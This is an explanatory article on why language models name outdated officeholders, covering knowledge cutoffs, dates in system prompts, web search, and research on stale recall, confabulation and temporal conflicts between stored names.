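# Stale knowledge and false belief in language models' answers about who holds power

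## How can an answer about who holds office be wrong?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. When people ask these assistants who governs a country or who won an election, some of the answers name people who have left office. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German public broadcaster's account of an audit by 22 media organisations in 18 countries, gives two examples. Assistants named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO when Mark Rutte already held the post.

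Wrong answers about who holds office can have different causes. For example, a model might name Joe Biden as president of the United States after 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Its training text may stop before that day, or the model may output the older name even though the text runs well past it. The answer may also be part of a false claim about the 2024 election that the model maintains even when a user supplies the evidence against it.

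An outdated answer about who holds office is still false. "Biden is president" was false on 21 January 2025, whatever produced it. To diagnose the error, it matters more whether the answer was ever true. "Biden is president" had been true for four years, so it may be wrong only because it is out of date. "Biden won the 2024 election" was never true, so no accurate text, however old, could have reported it as fact, and old information alone cannot explain the error. Old information may have made the error more likely, for instance by leaving a gap that led to a guess, but the guess still needs its own explanation.

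### One question, with and without search

Suppose that in June 2025 someone asks a language model, "Who is the chancellor of Germany?", and the model's training text ends in January 2025. The Bundestag, the German parliament, elected Merz chancellor on 6 May 2025, and he replaced Scholz the same day.

Without access to outside sources, the model has only its stored knowledge, which is what it can answer from its trained weights alone. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts its training text well. They contain no table with a row for Germany that an engineer could update when a government falls. In text from between December 2021 and January 2025, the words "German chancellor" often appear next to Scholz's name, and in text from the sixteen years before that, they often appear next to Angela Merkel's. The most likely continuation of "German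 chancellor" is "Olaf Scholz". That answer was correct in January and is wrong by June, but the model gives it just as fluently, so a reader who did not already know the answer would have no sign of the error.

This model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, is January 2025. Developers publish such a date for most models. A single date is a simplification, because the training data can cover some subjects up to a much later date than others. The effective cutoff for a subject, the date when the model's knowledge of it ends, is often earlier than the stated one. In the model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may end in January 2025 in some domains. Merz's election falls between the two dates, and the card does not list the domains, so a user cannot tell from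 it whether the model's stored knowledge includes the election.

Most assistants give the model a system prompt before the user's question. It contains the developer's standing instructions and often today's date. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, publishes the system prompts of its own apps. A programmer who calls the same model from other software has to write one or do without. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a slot that the app fills with the current date and time. The slot is part of an instruction to answer as a highly informed person from the end of June 2026 would if talking to someone from the date in the slot.

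A date in the prompt cannot supply Merz's name, but it does give the model a reason to doubt its stored answer. With "June 2025" in its input, the model in the example has enough information to work out that its knowledge is five months old. Text from January 2025 would also have mentioned that Germany was to vote in February. A good answer from the same stored knowledge would then be that Scholz was chancellor as of January 2025, that an election was due, and that the office may have changed hands. That answer is true whenever anyone reads it. Tying an answer to the right date is called temporal grounding, and it includes recognising when one's information may be out of date. Anthropic explicitly asks Claude to do this for current officeholders by giving its latest information from before the cutoff, noting that it may be outdated, and pointing to web search.

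A developer can also put the newer fact in the system prompt. The 9 November 2026 version in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes the fact that Trump defeated Kamala Harris in 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025. The model relies on its stored knowledge for any office the developer has not covered this way.

The remaining route is web search, which the app offers the model as a tool. The model writes a query, a search engine finds pages, and the app adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model then generates its answer from all of this input. In June 2025, almost any recent page on the German government would have added Merz's name to the input. Search doesn't change the weights, so the same model will name Scholz if asked again without search.

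Web search can correct an outdated answer only if several conditions are met. Search has to be switched on. Anthropic lists it among the features that users of its apps can turn off, and notes in its *Models overview* that an administrator can disable it for an entire organisation. The model then has to run a search instead of answering at once, the pages it finds have to be current, and the answer has to follow those pages where they differ from the name the model learned in training. In the audit, journalists were told that Scholz was chancellor a month after he had left office. The audit covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which can search the web, so having search available did not prevent the error.

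### How far behind current models are

A model's cutoff is already in the past when the model reaches the public. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. OpenAI launched that model on 3 September, at first for selected customers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

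| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Time since the cutoff, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | end of June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, in some domains January 2025 | September 2026 | 8 months, in some domains 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | end of January 2025 | October 2025 | 22 months |

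These models were between two and nine months behind on the day they came out, counting from the later of Google's two dates. The gap then grows for as long as the developer keeps the model in service, which can be long enough for many governments to change hands. Anthropic has released a successor to Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku 5.5, and gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for all its newest models. Yet it was still revising the older Haiku's system prompt in November 2026, more than 21 months after the date up to which it calls that model's knowledge reliable.

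A newly released model can also have outdated knowledge. Google's *Gemini models* lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a latest update of November 2025 and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. By that November, Merz had been German chancellor for half a year. Someone who chose the model because it was the latest, and left search off, was relying on information from before the German election.

### An office as a series of tenures

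It helps to write down what kind of fact is at stake. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, treat the answer to a question about an office as a function of time. The main business of their paper is a search for signs of outdated facts inside a model's internal activity, but its notation is useful on its own. An office is a series of tenures, each consisting of a holder, a start and an end. For the German chancellorship the latest entries are:

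- (Angela Merkel, 22 November 2005, 8 December 2021)
- (Olaf Scholz, 8 December 2021, 6 May 2025)
- (Friedrich Merz, 6 May 2025, open)

Each tenure includes its first day and excludes its last, so no date has two holders. Let *a*(*t*) be the person in office at time *t*. For the German chancellorship, *a*(January 2025) is Scholz and *a*(June 2025) is Merz. The question "Who is the chancellor?" has no answer until *t* is fixed, and the present tense implicitly sets *t* to the moment of asking. A model's weights don't contain that moment. Unless the input states the date or the model infers it from the input, the model answers for whatever *t* its training text made most likely.

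Elbadry and colleagues avoid this difficulty by putting a year in every question, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" Ordinary users seldom include one, so their questions test both which officeholders the model has stored and which date it treats as the present.

The condition for a fact having changed since the cutoff now takes one line. With *τ* for the cutoff, the fact has changed if

*a*(*τ*) ≠ *a*(now).

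Suppose a model's training data ends in January 2025 and a user asks in June 2025 who the German chancellor is. The fact has changed, because Scholz held the office at the cutoff and Merz holds it when the question is asked. If the developer had collected text up to the end of May, Merz would be chancellor at both dates. Whether the fact has changed depends only on the world and the cutoff, and it doesn't determine what the model will answer. The model may find the new officeholder through search, or it may get the answer wrong even when the fact hasn't changed.

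The formula can miss a change when a former officeholder returns. Trump was president until January 2021 and again from January 2025. A model whose training text ended in mid-2020 would name Trump in 2026 and be right. The formula would treat the fact as unchanged, even though the training text predates Biden's entire presidency. The rule that Elbadry and colleagues actually apply, in their appendix, handles this case better because it counts a fact as changed when the correct holder's tenure began after the cutoff, as Trump's second term did.

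Election results differ from facts about who holds office because they don't change over time. The 2024 US presidential election had no winner until it was held, and its winner has been the same ever since. Winning is also a separate event from taking office, which in this case came eleven weeks later. A model trained on text up to December 2024 could have correctly learned both that Trump had won and that Biden was president. Asked in 2026, it would be right about the election and wrong about the office, and that combination would suggest outdated training data rather than a rejection of the election result.

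### The kinds of wrong answer

Elbadry and colleagues sort wrong answers by looking up the name a model gives in a list of who held the role and when. They took these lists from Wikidata, a public database of facts, as it stood on 27 April 2026. They asked 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Their examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model whose cutoff they put at September 2022.

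When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, that model named Tom Wolf. Wolf was in office at the model's September 2022 training cutoff, and Josh Shapiro replaced him in January 2023. The cutoff is enough to explain the answer.

The same model, asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, named Thomas Tuchel. The right answer was Luis Enrique, who was appointed in 2023, after the model's cutoff. But Tuchel had left in December 2020, and the club had employed two other coaches by September 2022. The cutoff therefore explains why the model did not name Luis Enrique, but not why it named Tuchel, who was already a former coach in the later part of its training text. Of the two errors in the DW audit, a cutoff in January 2025 would likewise explain naming Scholz, who was still chancellor then, but not Stoltenberg, who had handed NATO over to Rutte in October 2024.

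Elbadry and colleagues call the Tuchel case "stale-recall". Their appendix uses that label for holders whose tenure ended before the cutoff, and "obsolete-current" for those who were in office at the cutoff but have since been replaced. The labels can mislead because the main text describes "stale-recall" as the retrieval of a holder who was correct during training, which sounds more like Wolf. Both answers are stale in the plain sense that each was true at an earlier date and the model gave it as if it were still true.

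A model can also name someone who never held the post. Asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, Llama-2 named Bilić, but the correct answer was Jelavić. Bilić is a well-known name in Croatian football, but it isn't in the list of Lokomotiva's coaches. The answer was never true, and Elbadry and colleagues class it as a confabulation. The person named in such an answer may be real even though the link to the post is invented.

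On facts that had changed, Llama-2 produced 864 confabulations, compared with 355 answers of the Wolf and Tuchel kinds combined. Gemma-2-9B, a later model from Google, produced 135 and 127. Two features of the study probably inflate the confabulation counts. The procedure classifies any answer it cannot match unambiguously as a confabulation, so some may name real former holders. Many of the posts are also far more obscure than a national presidency, on which training text is plentiful. Even so, the counts are a reason not to assume that a wrong name is an old one.

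This name-matching works on a single short answer (the study cut each one off at 25 tokens, or fragments of words). Other errors show only in what a model does with a claim, and seeing them takes a longer exchange. The cases that follow are constructed examples.

A user tells the model with the January 2025 cutoff that Merz became chancellor in May, and it replies that no such change has taken place. This is denial, which means asserting that a real event did not happen when the model only has grounds to say it doesn't know. The model lacks the same information when it simply answers "Scholz", but here it also treats its lack of evidence about May 2025 as grounds for claiming that nothing changed. The same reply would be an error even if the user had made the event up and the reply happened to be right.

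The opposite failure is to accept a user's false premise. Suppose a user asks which ministers Chancellor Robert Habeck appointed after winning the February 2025 election. Habeck, the Green candidate, did not win. A model that responds with a list of ministers has accepted the false premise. If asked neutrally who the chancellor is, the same model might well name Scholz, in which case the error came mostly from the question's wording, not the model's stored knowledge. Anthropic tries to prevent both failures with one instruction in the Haiku 4.5 prompt, which is to avoid agreeing with or denying claims about events after January 2025, since the model cannot verify them without search.

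Endorsing a false claim is the most serious error to attribute to a model, and it takes the most evidence to establish. A model endorses a false claim when it maintains the claim across different wordings and against contrary evidence, even though it has the information to answer correctly. For example, a model with a June 2026 cutoff might name Biden as the winner of the 2024 election, name him again when the user rephrases the question, and persist even when its input includes the official count, which Trump won by 312 electoral votes to 226. Persistence alone does not show endorsement, because a model that has never received the newer fact can also be hard to correct. Having stored the right answer does not show it either, since a model can store both names and output the more frequent one. A single wrong answer does not establish that the model persists in the claim or that it has stored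 the correct answer.

Whether an answer names the officeholder at the cutoff or someone who had already left depends on which cutoff the evaluator uses, and developers sometimes publish more than one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the system prompt gives the end of January 2025, and a comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives February 2025. Both dates mark the limit of what the company considers reliable knowledge. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, also from Anthropic, says the training data extends to July 2025. Suppose Haiku 4.5 answers "Olaf Scholz" with search off. By the January date, Scholz was the chancellor at the cutoff, and the obvious explanation is that the model's stored knowledge lacks the newer fact. By the July date, Scholz had been out of office for two months, and the training text very likely included reports of Merz's election. In that case, the model would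 have produced the older name despite having been trained on both.

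## Why do models name a predecessor when they have learned of the successor?

If Claude Haiku 4.5, with search off, names Scholz as chancellor even though its training text runs past Merz's election, the cause could be either a knowledge gap or a temporal conflict. In a knowledge gap, the training text included too few reports about Merz for the model to learn that he had become chancellor. In a temporal conflict, the model has stored both names but gives the older one a higher probability when the question mentions no date. Rewording the question may be enough to get the right name in a conflict, but a gap requires new information from search or further training.

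### Why recent changes leave a weak trace

When Haiku 4.5's training data ended, people had written about Scholz as chancellor for 41 months and about Merz as chancellor for two. People also keep writing about a period long after it ends, so at any cutoff the most recent months have less text about them than they eventually will.

Web pages also often stay online after the facts on them have changed. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies large parts of the web at regular intervals. A page from 2022 that names Scholz as chancellor can enter a 2026 copy if it is still online. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) traced the Wikipedia text in the training data of RedPajama, an open model from 2023. Although its builders had added a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the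 data were versions from before 2023.

Developers run software to remove repeated text from training data, but it misses copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. An old version of an article can therefore remain in the data several times, while the newest version typically appears once. The RefinedWeb dataset excludes every page from Wikipedia's own site but still contains Wikipedia text copied by other websites.

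To measure the effect on models, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the model's perplexity on each version, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For RedPajama, this cutoff was in mid-2019, almost four years before the date of the Wikipedia copy its builders had added.

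Three older models, Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, exactly matched the date of their Wikipedia copy, March 2020. The builders of their shared dataset had deliberately included that copy three times. A version of Pythia trained without the extra copies did not show the sharp minimum and matched an earlier date. This comparison is the study's best evidence that repetition matters, because the two versions of Pythia differ mainly in how often the same text occurs.

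The method has limits. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, which develops the open OLMo models, co-author Marc Marone notes that the team also analysed closed models but could not verify the results without those models' training data. Perplexity is also an average over a whole passage, so it cannot show which officeholder a model would name. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts, each worded three ways, and found that the answers did not point clearly to one year.

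### Dating a model's knowledge by asking about events

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs from models' answers, a method that also works for closed models. The researchers wrote 1,713 questions, roughly seven per week, about news events since 2021 that were hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. An algorithm then searched for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

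It found two such dates for Claude Sonnet 4, whose stated cutoff was January 2025. The average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The model's knowledge therefore became patchier almost two years before the stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first trained the model on text up to early 2023 and later added a more limited selection.

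Their results table gives a reason to doubt that explanation. Eleven of the 35 models have a break on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and the nine companies that developed them are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training at the same time. The shared dates would make more sense if the questions became harder from that point on, or if the models shared a source of web text that had less material after it. The drop may also come partly from models declining more questions. The prompt told them to admit when they did not know, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second.

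For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the algorithm found a single break in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues attribute to OpenAI. The model declined only 32% of questions after the break.

Current models follow their stated cutoffs more closely, at least in finance. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 four-option questions about the financial facts of each month from January 2023 to September 2026, so guessing scores 25%. The paper fits a curve to each model's monthly accuracy, with a high level, a straight decline and a low level. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy declines for eight months, from October 2025 until it reaches its low level in June 2026, the model's stated cutoff. The timing varies by subject, and the model reaches its low level in March 2026 on market movements but not until August on economic policy and public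 affairs. GPT-6 Astra reaches its low level in June 2026, although OpenAI gives its cutoff as 30 April, so a stated cutoff can also be too early.

In Li and colleagues' tests, Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions about financial news fell from 37% for January 2025 to 27% for February, close to guessing, although its training data runs to July. If its knowledge of politics ended at the same time, the answer "Scholz" comes from a knowledge gap. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions, most estimates of the cutoff fell between July 2024 and April 2025, all of which is before Merz's election. However, the model may still have learned of Merz, because a new chancellor gets far more coverage than most financial news, and a model can know individual facts from months in which it does badly overall.

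### Testing whether a model has stored both names

A model can answer wrongly because it never learned the newer fact or because it learned both the old and the new one, so a falling score doesn't show which happened. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022, thousands of questions whose answers had changed at least five times, or nearly that often, since 2000. The model's answers best matched the facts as of 2019. They then trained it further on questions paired with the answers that were correct in 2022, and tested it on questions from other Wikipedia pages. Its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%, even though the prompts gave no date. The extra training did not cover the test pages, so the model had very likely already learned many of those answers.

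Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, turned the idea into a test for individual offices. They use a score, *s*(name | question), which is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a name as the answer to a question. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less probable text. Averaging over tokens keeps long names comparable with short ones. A model has a temporal conflict about an office if two conditions hold:

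- *s*(predecessor | plain question) > *s*(successor | plain question)
- *s*(successor | dated question) > *s*(predecessor | dated question)

The plain question has the form "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" The dated question adds a date from the successor's time in office, as in "As of 2023, who was the chancellor of Germany?" The formal definition requires the successor to be much more probable under the dated question, but the published counts include cases where the successor is more probable by any margin.

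A change of order alone could happen between two names that the model barely connects with the office. Hossain and colleagues therefore add a recovery filter:

*s*(successor | dated question) ≥ −3.

The newer fact counts as absent from a model if the successor's name has an average probability below roughly 5% per token (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). This threshold was fixed before the later analyses.

The following scores are invented to show how the test sorts two offices.

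| Office | Name | Plain question | Dated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| German chancellor | Angela Merkel (predecessor) | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| German chancellor | Olaf Scholz (successor) | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Mayor of a small town | Former mayor | −3.1 | −4.3 |
| Mayor of a small town | New mayor | −3.6 | −3.8 |

For the chancellorship, the model favors Merkel when the prompt has no date, but adding a date puts Scholz ahead. Scholz's score of −0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 50% per token, well above the threshold, so this is a temporal conflict. Adding a date also reverses the order for the mayor, but the successor's score of −3.8 corresponds to only about 2% per token. Under the test, that fact counts as absent, and the model's preference for the former mayor counts as the result of a knowledge gap.

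The line between the two depends on the threshold. At −4, the mayor would count as a conflict too. The average also favors long names. Suppose the model gives the first token of a four-token name a probability of 0.1% and each of the others 95%, because a familiar name is easy to complete once begun. The average is about −1.8, which passes easily, although the model would begin that name only once in a thousand answers. Passing the filter is therefore weaker evidence of stored knowledge than "5% per token" suggests.

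### How often the conflict occurs

Hossain and colleagues applied the test to 8,746 changes of officeholder from Wikidata, dated between 2010 and 2024. The posts are heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each predecessor had served at least 180 days, and the handover dates had to match to within 60 days. These checks were automatic, and a planned manual audit of 200 records was unfinished at publication.

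They tested four open-weight base models, which have downloadable weights and no training as chat assistants: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen-2.5. These models have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind current assistants.

When asked the plain question, each model scored the predecessor higher than the successor in 53–54% of all records. Most of these cases were not temporal conflicts. Among the records that passed the filter, the share of conflicts ranged from 4.1% in the smallest model to 10.3% in Llama.

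In the published totals for Llama, the filter removed about a third of the records as absent. In at least another eighth, the successor passed the filter but the predecessor still ranked higher, even when the question included a date. The test counts these records as neither gaps nor conflicts, and they outnumber the conflicts, which make up about 7% of all records.

The same totals imply that adding a date sometimes moved a model's preference away from the successor. Before filtering, the date moved Llama's preference to the successor in 7.3% of records and away in about 2.8%. In the smallest model the figures were 2.4% and 1.9%, so much of what looks like a conflict in that model may be noise from the change of wording.

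Conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 6.6% to 23.5% depending on the model, compared with 2.4% to 7.3% for all posts together. Both ranges are unfiltered, and the head-of-state rates are imprecise because the data included only 183 changes of head of state. The pattern is still plausible, because a model can only have a conflict about an office if it has learned both names, and the press covers a new president far more than a new football coach or mayor. The overall rates probably understate the problem for the offices that most users ask about.

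### What a date changes

After identifying the conflict cases, Hossain and colleagues tried simpler ways of getting the successor's name. Putting the relevant year before the plain question, as in "In 2023:", moved the successor ahead of the predecessor in 61–81% of these cases. Telling the models to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15–42%.

A case counted as a conflict only if the "As of 2023" wording had already put the successor ahead. The 61–81% therefore shows that a second dated wording usually works where a first one did, not that a date would correct most outdated answers.

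A higher score also does not mean that the model will output the name. When the models wrote freely, the successor's name appeared in at most 21% of the conflict cases, whatever the prompt. They often named nobody, as in the reply that Sri Lanka's head of state "is the President". This is partly because they were base models, which often continue a question in such ways.

### Changing the answer from inside

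Hossain and colleagues also intervened in the models' computation. These language models process their input in 28 or 32 successive layers, depending on the model. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones affect the answer.

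For each layer, they ran the dated question and saved the activations of its last token after that layer. They then ran the plain question and put the saved activations in the same place. If the successor now scored higher than the predecessor, the copied activations contained the information that decides between the two names. In roughly the first 60% of layers, the swap almost never changed the answer. At the best layer, it changed the answer in 72–85% of conflict cases.

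This places the effect of the date in the later layers, but the evidence is uneven. In Llama, the swap works best at the last layer, where it does little more than copy the dated run's prediction for the start of the name. The Qwen results are more informative because the swap works best several layers before the end.

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether one general change to the activations could have the same effect as a date. They averaged the changes that adding a date had made to the activations across conflict cases. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that they could add to the activations of any plain question. For comparison, they added a random direction of the same length.

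| Model | Conflicts among records passing the filter | Successor ahead after date prefix | After patching at the best layer | After adding the learned direction | After adding a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 78% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5% | 79% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 81% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

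In the Qwen models the learned direction worked at least twice as often as the random one, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. In Mistral and Llama it worked only five and seven percentage points more often. The random direction changed the answer in up to 31% of cases, which suggests that in many conflicts the two names were almost equally likely. The date prefix worked better than the learned direction in all four models. The researchers also had to supply the list of conflicts themselves, because their automatic detector performed close to chance.

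### Do larger models do the same?

Phan and Nguyen (*ViAdminShift*, 2026) found a similar pattern in current assistants, with provinces instead of officeholders. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Phan and Nguyen gave 67 models the old addresses of various places and asked which province each place belongs to. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models met this threshold, including GPT-6 and several recent Claude models.

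Without such a hint, 14 of the 20 models gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, some models gave it every time. A date is a fairer cue than a mention of the reform, because mentioning the reform can prompt a guess. MiniMax-M3, which had not learned of the changes, rose from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reform. With only a date, it and two similar models stayed at or below 8%. However, adding a date also led Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to wrongly assign places in unchanged provinces to neighbouring ones.

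The 11% figure makes some models look worse than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually after the old one. And someone who asks using an old address may want the old province. Phan and Nguyen checked this by asking with places' post-reform names. When those names had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province 82% of the time, while Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so at most 1% of the time. The wording of the question therefore explains much of the effect in the Claude models.

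None of this establishes why models give the older name. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the older fact appears more often in training, but they did not count how often each name occurs in the training text. The experiment with repeated Wikipedia copies in Pythia fits that explanation, but another of their results fits it less well. If the frequency of names on the web were the cause, models trained on similar web text should have conflicts about the same offices. Yet of the 1,287 changes that produced a conflict in at least one of the four models, only six did so in all four. Differences in training cutoff and random noise may explain some of this. A direct test would be to count how often each name is linked to the office in the public training data of a model such as OLMo, then check whether the model is more likely to give the more frequent name.

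## Does a model know what year it is, and does it reason from that?

Today's date in the system prompt gives a model reason to doubt that the officeholder it remembers is still in office, but the model has to make that inference itself. Suppose its knowledge ends in June 2024 and the prompt gives the date as December 2026. To conclude that the German chancellor it remembers may have left office, the model has to treat December 2026 as the present, recognize that its information ends in mid-2024, and know roughly how long chancellors serve and when elections fall.

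Models often give the wrong date for their knowledge cutoff. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the date Anthropic publishes. This error at least favours caution, because it makes the model's information seem older than it is. Some models have also disputed the current date, as Gemini 3 did in November 2025.

### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

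*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, uses two measures of the year a model treats as the present, the implied year and the stated year. The implied year is based on verb tense. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "is", "are" or "will". The implied year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. The stated year is the average answer to ten prompts that call for the year directly, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

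Across 13 base models, the year implied by a model's verb tenses differed from its training cutoff by about 10 months on average. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.7 years on the same models. That method dates the Wikipedia versions a model fits best, which can be much older than its newest training text. Its larger error therefore doesn't make verb tense the better guide to what a model knows. A model whose verb tenses imply 2023 may still name officeholders from years earlier.

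The implied year comes from the text a model first trains on. OLMo 2 trained first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, selected one. The implied year of its one-billion-weight version moved from 2021 in the first stage to 2023 in the second. The researchers also counted which tenses followed "In [year] there" in samples of the same text, and the counts gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

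The year a model states comes from fine-tuning, the further training on example conversations that turns a base model into an assistant. Before fine-tuning, the small OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years between prompts. Afterwards it always answered 2023, the most common year in the examples. When Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 200 added to every year in the examples, the model answered 2223.

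### Three ways to change the year

The researchers next tried to move both the stated year and the implied year to a chosen target. They put "The current year is [target]" in the system prompt, fine-tuned models on examples with shifted years, and edited selected weights directly. The table below shows the results for versions of the small OLMo 2 model, with the stated year first and the implied year second in each cell.

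| Target | Year in the system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at the implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
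| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

No method reliably changed both years. Fine-tuning came closest, but only for targets within a couple of decades of the original year, and the implied year matched exactly for only one of eight targets. Weight edits changed the targeted year but barely changed the other.

The prompting test covered all 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, and the implied year matched it in 1.7%. The 94.6% came from a model whose fine-tuning examples already had a year in the system prompt. Without that preparation, the same model stated the target year in 50.7% of cases.

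The 1.7% match rate understates how well prompting would work in ordinary use, because most of the target years would never appear in a real system prompt. The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only the twelve targets in that range. It matched six of them, which gives the 1.7%, whereas an implied year that never changed would have matched one. Prompting with a plausible year therefore seems to have had some effect on the model's grammar, but not a reliable one.

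Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, stated the target year every time, but their implied years matched it in 53% and 1% of cases, respectively. In two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-2B, the implied year matched more often than the stated one. All four models are smaller than those behind the leading assistants.

### Presidents and election winners

Verb tense is at best an indirect sign of what a model treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues also replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after the models' cutoff, yet the models preferred the past tense. The tense pattern seems to depend on the prompt containing a numeric year, which a question such as "Who is the chancellor?" does not have.

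The researchers' test with 18 recurring facts is closer to that question. They asked two sizes of OLMo 2 for the latest instance of each, including the winner of the US presidential election and the leaders of Britain, Germany, Italy and Brazil. They then worked out in which years each answer would have been right. At the models' 2023 cutoff, the right answers included Joe Biden, Rishi Sunak and Olaf Scholz.

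The base models gave the answer that was correct at the cutoff only 4% of the time. In 81% of cases they gave an answer that had been correct earlier, and in the remaining 15% they named someone or something that had never held the title. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and answered correctly 25% of the time. These figures pool political offices with Nobel prizes and sporting events. Still, the base models named outdated winners and officeholders even though their grammar implied that the year was 2023 or 2024, so getting the year roughly right did not make their answers current.

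### What a date in the system prompt can do

The usual remedy is to put today's date in the system prompt. The OLMo 2 results show that a model can repeat that date correctly while other parts of its output still reflect its training text. A developer who tests the remedy by asking "What year is it?" therefore learns little about how the model will answer questions about officeholders. The researchers did not measure whether the date changed which president a model named or how confidently it did so, so the date may still help with those questions.

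Phan and Nguyen came closer to measuring that by testing models that had learned of the 2025 mergers of Vietnam's provinces. They put today's date in the system prompt and asked which province a place belongs to, naming its old ward and district. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. When the date was instead put in the question, written as "as of" and the month, such answers became less common in all eight models they compared, falling by 74 percentage points in GPT-6.

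The same "today is" sentence also worked better in the question than in the system prompt for six of the eight models, so wording alone doesn't explain the difference. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may establish the current date, while one in the question may limit what the question is about.

Reasoning helped, but even with it switched on and the date in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi K3 gave only the old province in 70–78% of answers. Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province first 90% of the time. When the question included "as of", seven of eight reasoning models never gave the old province alone. On the service the researchers used, GPT-5.5 gave the current date correctly in all seven checks but still answered plain questions about old addresses with the old province.

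These results may not carry over to officeholders. One reason is that old addresses are ambiguous. Another is that people don't expect provinces to change every few years, so a later date gives a model little reason to suspect that they have. Elected offices can change hands that often, so the passage of time alone is a reason to doubt an old answer. A date may therefore help more with questions about presidents than it did with these addresses.

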